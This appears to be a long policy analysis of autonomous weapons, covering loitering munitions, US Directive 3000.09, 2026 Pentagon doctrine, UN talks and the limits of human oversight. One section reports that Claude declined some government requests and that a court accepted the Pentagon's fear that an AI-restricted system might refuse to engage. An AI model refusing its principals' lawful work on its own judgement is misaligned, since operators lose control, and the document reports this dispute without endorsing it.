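| Case | What people set beforehand | Evidence that software chose the target |
|---|---|---|
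| Harpy | Area and types of radar | Strong for the design, limited for use in combat |
| Zaporizhzhia drones | A petrol station and trained types of object | Fairly strong for the type of drone, weaker for the one that killed |
| V2U | Probably a route or area and types of target | Fairly strong, but almost all from Ukrainian sources |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unknown | Weak: the UN panel described an ability, not a confirmed attack |
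| Chasiv Yar | An area | Very weak: one developer's account |

Better evidence may be hard to get. An attack without a data link leaves no video feed or operator's log, as Small Wars Journal notes, so investigators depend on the wreckage. At Zaporizhzhia, they were lucky that some of the drones did not explode and that the Russians had not encrypted the computers.

### Was full autonomy absent from Ukraine?

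In March 2025 Bondar concluded in a report for CSIS that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. In June the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets independently. Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, also from 2025, reached a similar conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. In April 2026 Bondar found in a second CSIS report that Russia had probably fielded an autonomous weapon.

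The difference is partly a matter of definition. The test in the 2025 study was whether a system could achieve its goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A drone with a cheap computer that recognises propane tanks falls far short of that standard but still meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. Bondar's later report makes much the same distinction, describing Russia's progress as "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive autonomy.

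The 2025 study also relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American companies, who knew little about Russian experiments. The V2U probably reached the front only weeks before the study appeared. CSIS's conclusion was therefore reasonable at the time but is now out of date. If Kokhanovskyy's claim is true, the conclusion was already wrong when it was published, but a single unconfirmed account is not enough to establish that. The Institute for the Study of War's assessment is harder to defend, since reports of the V2U had already been circulating for a month.

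Most AI-guided drones on both sides of the Ukraine war still attack a target that a person has designated. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, although she thought hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years.

### How area and time weaken control

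The person who launches a weapon knows most about the target area when she last checks it. After that, people and vehicles move. The table shows how far someone walking at 5 km/h and a car at 50 km/h could travel between that check and the strike.

| Situation | Time since the last human check | Person on foot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance over 500 m at 100 km/h | 18 seconds | 25 m | 250 m |
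| Flight of 14 km at 100 km/h to a chosen site | 8.4 minutes | 700 m | 7 km |
| V2U at the end of a one-hour flight | 1 hour | 5 km | 50 km |
| Harpy after two and a half hours | 2.5 hours | 12.5 km | 125 km |

These times assume that the operator checked the area at launch, or at lock-on for terminal guidance. An operator who relied on a satellite picture from the day before knows less. The age of the information matters less for a radar on a hill than for a truck on a road, and it matters least where no civilians can reach the target.

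A larger search area creates a different problem, because the software has more chances to make a mistake. The expected number of false matches is

area searched × civilian objects per square kilometre × share that the software mistakes for a target

A V2U can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. If it spends 15 minutes reaching its search area and 45 minutes searching with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide, it will search 22.5 square kilometres. If there are five civilian vehicles in each square kilometre and the software mistakes one in 100 for a military vehicle, each flight will produce about 1.1 false matches. At 50 flights a day, that is about 56 false matches, any of which could lead to an attack if the drone has not already found a real target.

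Near the front, where most civilians have fled, there might be one civilian vehicle for every ten square kilometres. The same software would then make about one false match every 44 flights. So the choice of area can matter more than the quality of the software. A developer would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000 to make the populated district as safe as the area near the front.

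Halving either the width or the length of the search halves the number of false matches, which is one reason proposed treaties would limit the area and duration of an attack as well as the type of target. But these limits also reduce what the weapon can do. An army sends a drone to search because it does not know where the enemy is, and the less it knows, the larger the area it will want to search. PAX reported in 2021 that newer weapons were covering larger areas, searching for longer and recognising more types of target, including people. Each of these changes enlarges the set of possible targets, even if the operator follows the same steps before launch.

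## What governments require for autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so an army that wants its drones to search a larger area for longer has to comply only with the general law of war and its own government's policy. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions, but it does not explicitly require a person to approve each attack.

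### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system in the usual way, as a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself once activated. This includes weapons with a supervisor who can veto an attack, so Phalanx and Patriot count when they are in automatic mode.

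A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" is not. An operator who sends a drone against six tanks she has seen on a road is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she sends the same drone to look for tanks to attack in a valley, she is using an autonomous one. A weapon that steers itself to the target in the last stage of flight is still semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target.

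Missiles that find their target only after launch are harder to classify. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. The same missile may count as an autonomous weapon if a crew fires it at a road where they saw a convoy an hour earlier.

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American diplomats argue that the right level varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). For example, a defence against drones might need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a city.

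This rule does not require a human in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. The directive also sets out how to approve weapons that select their own targets, which implies that it does not ban them. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

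The directive's text requires less than the Lieber Institute article claims. The article says that, in practice, commanders and operators must keep the ability to intervene and override, but by definition only "operator-supervised" weapons must let an operator stop an attack. Other autonomous weapons need clear procedures for activating and deactivating their functions, and they must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must break off or ask the operator for further input. A drone without a radio link could comply by breaking off automatically.

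The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a two-hour search of a whole district can comply with it.

### Senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is responsible for research at the development stage and for acquisition at the fielding stage. Before fielding, they have to verify, among other things, that:

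- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement with the weapon, its displays and their training
- testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- lawyers have reviewed whether it is legal

The weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside what the officials approved. Drone developers may retrain their software every few months, so whoever decides which changes are substantial has much influence over how often a weapon is reviewed again.

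The table applies the directive to several systems as if American forces used them.

| System and use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Kolibri drone flying to a target its pilot has confirmed | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx defending a crewed ship against missiles in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Automatic gun that fires at people approaching a base | Autonomous | Yes |
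| Harpy or V2U searching an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |
| Maven proposing targets | Probably outside, because it is not itself a weapon | No |

The exemption for Phalanx covers supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks. It applies only if the targets are objects such as missiles, not people. The exemption is reasonable because crews may have only seconds to respond, but it would also cover Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

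The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Armies are most likely to want new autonomous weapons quickly during a war, so the waiver may remove the review when officials have the most reason to be careful.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the process. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). A Pentagon spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review by 2019, or perhaps the reviews were secret. Outsiders also do not know whether officials have ever rejected a weapon.

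### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, but no public version had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. The 2023 directive is therefore still the latest public version.

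The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. About ten years passed between the first two versions, and drone software now changes much faster than that. However, annual revision makes it easier to loosen the rules gradually.

The memorandum gives no instruction to keep or drop the rule on human judgement. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Giving a supervisor a veto would meet that definition, and arguably so would having an officer read the logs after a strike and get the software changed.

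CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be updated to count the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Suppose one program finds a truck, another ranks it and a third assigns a drone to it. An officer then approves a list of 50 targets that includes the truck. The drone counts as semi-autonomous because a person formally selected its target, even though nobody may have looked at the truck. A definition that covered the whole chain would at least require officials to examine how these programs work together.

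The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around drones while the rules remain unclear. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Despite the command's name, many of its drones may have remote pilots.

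### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Directive 3000.09 regulates weapons, while a separate doctrine sets out how American forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and described it in a report carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a change from human approval to human veto. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

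Other passages in the doctrine are more cautious. They warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keep commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing the present, while the new chapter is about the future. The official did not explain which decisions are critical, which leaves room for exceptions. Phalanx already selects and fires at missiles in automatic mode, so the claim about AI is accurate only if the department does not count Phalanx's software as AI.

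The doctrine itself is not public, and the newest edition outsiders can read dates from 2018, so they cannot check whether the doctrine limits the kinds of attack that AI may initiate. Bloomberg's description would fit both a system that fires at incoming rockets and one that bombs buildings, although the case for a veto is much stronger in air defence.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that its AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today). Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement.

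After negotiations failed, Hegseth had the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. The designation kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

Two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the law in her case defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, under a law that covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a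 system. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, appeals court judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract through the way it trained Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. Claude had already declined some requests from government users. The court's majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI policy.

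Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not for use against an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

The ruling concerns purchasing law, so it does not settle whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or safe. The Pentagon reasonably argues that commanders and elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that software that might refuse an order in battle is dangerous. But this does not answer Anthropic's point about reliability, because a model that is too unreliable to choose targets would still be unreliable without the restriction.

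The dispute also makes the text of Directive 3000.09 more important, because OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon referred to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. Such a clause protects people only as far as the policy does, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target. Unless the contract fixes a particular version of the policy, the Pentagon can weaken the clause by rewriting the directive. The June memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict AI that the armed forces depend on.

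### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

**Britain** opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life, according to a Ministry of Defence policy paper from June 2022. The ministry accepts that such involvement can mean setting a system's operating limits in advance, although its policy sounds stricter than the American rule. A drone that searches an area without contact with its operators could therefore be acceptable if people had chosen the limits carefully enough. In 2023 Britain joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons that relied largely on existing law.

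**China** has called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but defines them very narrowly. According to its 2018 position paper for the UN talks, such a weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, have indiscriminate effects, and be able to learn and expand its functions by itself. Few if any existing weapons have all five features; the Harpy, for instance, does not learn.

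In 2022 China proposed distinguishing unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which people must be able to suspend at any time. This requirement is stricter than the American directive because it would rule out drones that have no radio link, which nobody can suspend. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 called for all relevant weapon systems to be "under human control", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

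**Russia** told the United Nations in 2024 that human control over weapons with AI is an important constraint, and that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But the Arms Control Association reports that Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. In papers for the UN talks, Russia has also defined lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned systems "other than ordnance". This could exclude the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia, because an exploding drone is arguably ordnance.

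**Israel** has argued in the UN talks that existing law is sufficient and that people will always exercise judgement at some point in a weapon's life. It also expects autonomous functions to have humanitarian benefits, for instance through greater precision. The Harpy, which Israel builds and exports, is compatible with this position if judgement during design and planning is enough.

These governments all endorse some human role, so their general statements make their positions seem closer than they are. They disagree about whether someone must be able to stop a weapon after a person has set its limits and launched it.

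### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon whose software keeps learning after launch is a likely example, because it may no longer behave as it did in tests. The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, but a sensor may not be able to recognise these conditions.

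For all other autonomous weapons, the organisation proposes a combination of four limits:

- Targets: only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- Scale: limits on how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how much force it uses.
- Situation: only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision: people must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off.

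The limit on targets is stricter than current law. An army may lawfully attack a petrol station if the enemy is using it for military purposes and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Recognising the station by its shape is not enough to judge how the enemy is using it, and under the proposal only people could make that judgement.

Phalanx could meet all four limits on a ship at sea, where it fires at missiles for a few seconds under supervision. The drones at Zaporizhzhia would have failed at least three, because Russia launched them at a petrol station in a city and could not stop them. The Harpy usually targets military radars, but some of these are near civilians, and it can search for hours.

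The proposed limit on the type of target protects people only if the weapon recognises its targets correctly. Patriot was supposed to fire at missiles under human supervision, so it would have met much of the proposed standard, yet it shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces these talks. In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts. The group adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019, confirming that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2024 it began work on a common draft.

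Much of the dispute over that draft was about the difference between judgement and control. At the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute.

The American wording concerns how a person makes the decision, while "control" concerns that person's influence over what the weapon does. A commander might study recent pictures of an area, conclude that it contains only enemy vehicles and launch a drone with no radio link. She has used judgement and care, but if a bus then enters the area, her only control over whether the drone attacks it comes from the limits she set before launch.

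The table shows how each standard would apply to such a drone.

| Standard | Could the drone comply? |
|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (American directive) | Yes, if it passes senior review |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" (American proposal) | Yes, if the commander is careful |
| "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" (March draft) | Disputed: depends on whether limits set beforehand count as control |
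| People can suspend the weapon at any time (Chinese proposal) | No |
| Effective supervision and timely intervention (Red Cross proposal) | No |

Anews reports that in September 2026 the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. Any participating state could have blocked the text, so both sides had to accept its wording on human judgement and control. Neither Anews nor Human Rights Watch (2026) reports what that wording was.

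In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed a weaker resolution that set up consultations. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the vote measures political support.

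The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate one. More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. But the convention decides by consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia objected, Mother Jones reports.

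The conference gave the experts two more years to continue developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are expected to recommend what legal form it should take. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts now have an agreed text to build on, but the states that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028.

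Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the convention, for example through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments also negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions outside the convention. The United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither. A treaty negotiated this way might come sooner and contain stricter rules, but it would probably not bind the countries that make many of these weapons.

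### Nuclear weapons

Governments find it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment, as the Arms Control Association documents:

| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
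| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use (2022, with the United States and Britain) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) |
| India | Decisions remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

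Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea are missing from the list.

Governments give up little by promising to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Leaders would very rarely have to decide whether to launch one, so human approval doesn't require the hundreds of reviewers needed for long lists of conventional targets. A mistaken launch could also kill millions of people, so even a small risk of a machine acting alone is unacceptable.

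The commitments to human control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. China's joint statement with the United States covers the decision to use them. The American, British and French wording also covers "informing" that decision, which includes detecting an attack and assessing the warning. A commitment that covers only the final decision would allow a government to automate those steps, and a human leader could then make the decision based on a false report of incoming missiles. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack that was not happening, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false.

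States have not agreed on what AI may do in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. Even with an agreement, compliance would be hard to check because states keep the details of their warning and command systems secret.

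## Whether requiring human involvement achieves its aims

Promises of human control, whether over nuclear launches or drones, rest on an argument that governments rarely spell out. It has four premises:

1. Serious decisions need human judgement if they are to be lawful, safe and accountable.
2. A person at a control point, such as an approval or a veto, supplies that judgement.
3. The control point still works when events move fast, when there are thousands of decisions and when an enemy jams the radio.
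4. Other people can verify that the control point exists.

If all four hold, a rule requiring human involvement does what its supporters want. Verification matters most for treaties, because a state is unlikely to give up a weapon without knowing whether its rivals have done the same. A country's rules for its own army or police can work without foreign inspectors, although someone at home still has to check that people follow them.

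### Accuracy, dignity and legal judgement

Machines may make fewer mistakes than people. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued around 2010 that robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it can wait for a suspect to shoot first because nobody dies if it is destroyed. Arkin was comparing robots with real soldiers, and in a 2006 American military survey, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

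Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 2 of every 100 engagements and a machine does so in 1. Requiring soldiers would then mean accepting one more wrongful attack per 100 engagements for the sake of something other than accuracy.

Some critics defend human involvement on grounds of dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not decide who dies, because it cannot grasp the value of a life. But a soldier who fires artillery at map coordinates doesn't consider the individual victims either, and most people in danger would probably prefer a lower chance of dying to an attacker who thinks about the value of their lives. The dignity argument is strongest against weapons that target people, and it gives no reason to have a person approve intercepting a missile.

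The need for legal judgement is a better answer to the claim about accuracy. Testers can measure how often a machine correctly identifies an object as a missile. They can't measure in the same way how well it judges whether harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, because the two have no common unit and testers have no set of correct answers to check against. The British air marshal Brian Burridge, whom DiNapoli quotes, said that under the law a human is expected to make the last assessment because someone has to "wrestle with ambiguity".

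*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a similar distinction for courts, police and welfare offices. Governments can automate decisions that follow fixed rules if the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. Decisions that apply a broad standard to an individual case need human discretion, however accurate the algorithm is. On this view, a well-tested system could intercept rockets over the sea largely by itself, but people would have to decide whether to attack a petrol station in a city.

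This still doesn't establish that a person must approve each attack, since a commander can also exercise judgement when she sets a weapon's limits. Accountability doesn't require such approval either. Blanchard and Goussac report that states adopted guiding principles in 2019 under which accountability cannot pass to machines. But the person accountable for an attack could be the commander who launched the weapon or the official who approved it for use.

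Another common reason for supervision is to correct bias. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, law lecturer Elliot Winter cites a Palestinian warning to the UN experts that a system might treat all men of military age as combatants. But a supervisor who shares a system's bias won't correct it. The Israeli officer who reportedly checked only that Lavender's targets were male was relying on much the same assumption.

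### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. They take three approaches. The weakest restrict only fully automated decisions, so an agency can escape the limits by adding a nominal reviewer. Others require that a person be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines the term.

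He found little evidence that any of this protects people. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which many policies recommend, can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong.

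Some policies are also contradictory. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences.

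Green's more serious criticism is that oversight rules make people comfortable with bad systems. Suppose an agency's caseworkers make 50 wrong decisions a year by themselves, while a program would make 100, of which reviewers would catch 40. Review would cut the program's errors by 40 per cent, but the agency would make 60 wrong decisions a year instead of 50. If the agency bought the program only because the law required human review, that requirement would have led to the extra errors.

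Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so his evidence does not show that oversight always fails. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a reviewer who catches only a quarter of the errors may be worth employing. An organisation can test how many errors she catches before it relies on her, which is close to what Green recommends.

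*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, raises a problem that training and better screens cannot fix. When general-purpose AI does the analysis, a person can verify it properly only by repeating the work, so the AI saves the promised time only if people relax the oversight. This argument is convincing for a summary of 10,000 intercepted messages, but less so where checking a result is much quicker than finding it. For example, an analyst needs days to find a warehouse in a thousand satellite pictures but only minutes to look at one recent picture of it.

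### The moral crumple zone

A person at a control point may add little judgement and still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisations behind it, at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored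 weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had made workers cut corners when testing valves.

Certification can produce the same result. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, as on Air France Flight 447, every certified part still counts as having worked correctly, so the failure is attributed to the pilots alone.

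The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and courts can divide responsibility more carefully, as the jury did when it found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash in Key Largo.

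Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. The screen showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses. The public heard about the accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are therefore most exposed to blame when an accident makes news immediately and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

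An officer who approves strikes is in that position. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility. If only the operator is blamed, her superiors have less reason to fix the system, so requiring human involvement for the sake of accountability can make another accident more likely.

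### Speed, jamming and escalation

DiNapoli quotes two American officials who said that human approval cannot keep up. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

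Speed matters more in some wars than in others. The physicist Jürgen Altmann notes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that the seconds people need to communicate and think hardly matter against a much weaker enemy. Against an equal one, that delay can mean losing the target or one's own weapon. Speed matters least in a planned strike, where the attacker can usually wait.

Jamming, which can cut the link between a weapon and its operator, is a harder problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls it the strongest military argument for autonomy, but losing the link also prevents anyone from stopping a mistake. ARI concludes that the arguments for and against autonomous attacks rest on the same facts.

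Requiring approval becomes less effective as the number of actions grows, even where the link works. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in a long task, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes having a person approve every one as impossible. That is too strong, since coding agents have asked for permission at each step, but users approved nearly everything. A person could instead watch the agent and intervene, but would need a signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one. The paper recommends combining the methods according to the stakes, with individual approval only for the most serious decisions.

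Fast autonomous systems on opposing sides could also escalate a conflict before any operator sees what is happening. Suppose two hostile fleets each have systems that respond to a threat within two seconds. One fleet's system misclassifies a radar signal as the start of an attack and fires at a drone, and the other fleet's system fires back. After a minute, the two sides could have made 30 moves before either admiral had heard about the first. Altmann warned in 2004 that if both opponents had such weapons, each would feel strong pressure to attack quickly.

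Analysts call the result a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that if a crash can happen in a tightly regulated market, a war could escalate even faster. The comparison is useful but incomplete. Missiles take time to fly and ships run out of them, so a battle has physical limits on its speed that automated trading lacks. But an exchange can halt all its traders at once, and nobody has that power over two navies. No known war has started through this kind of escalation. In a wargame that the RAND Corporation published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation, but one exercise with human players is weak evidence.

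ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defences such as Phalanx would be exempt. Five seconds is enough to stop an obvious mistake and would slow an exchange of fire, but it is too short for legal judgement, given that critics thought even 20 seconds far too short for Lavender's targets. A drone without a radio link could not comply.

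Other proposals build the restraint into the weapon system. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes automated warnings that pause an attack when they detect a risk factor. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that legal limits and escalation thresholds work better when they are built into the system than when they are applied through occasional outside review. Built-in limits keep working when communications are jammed, and they act as fast as the weapon does. But they also leave human judgement to the people who wrote the thresholds, perhaps years before the attack, and no one else can see that judgement.

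### Verifying that a person was in control

Two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for a person. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy might be "just a setting". States are unlikely to let foreigners read their weapons' code. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) reports hearing this objection to inspection repeatedly at the UN talks. Altmann notes that even if states allowed it, an army could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

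Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would because they can measure physical things. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used neutron detectors to tell permitted missiles from banned ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement exists for AI.

Altmann and Mark Gubrud therefore propose to check attacks afterwards. For a drone that a person operates remotely, the scheme works like this:

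1. The control station records what the operator saw, her hands on the controls, her commands and her identity. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The station sends its code to the drone straight after the attack. If the drone has stored the code, the radio link was working.
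4. Inspectors from an international body regularly collect the codes, while the army keeps the records.
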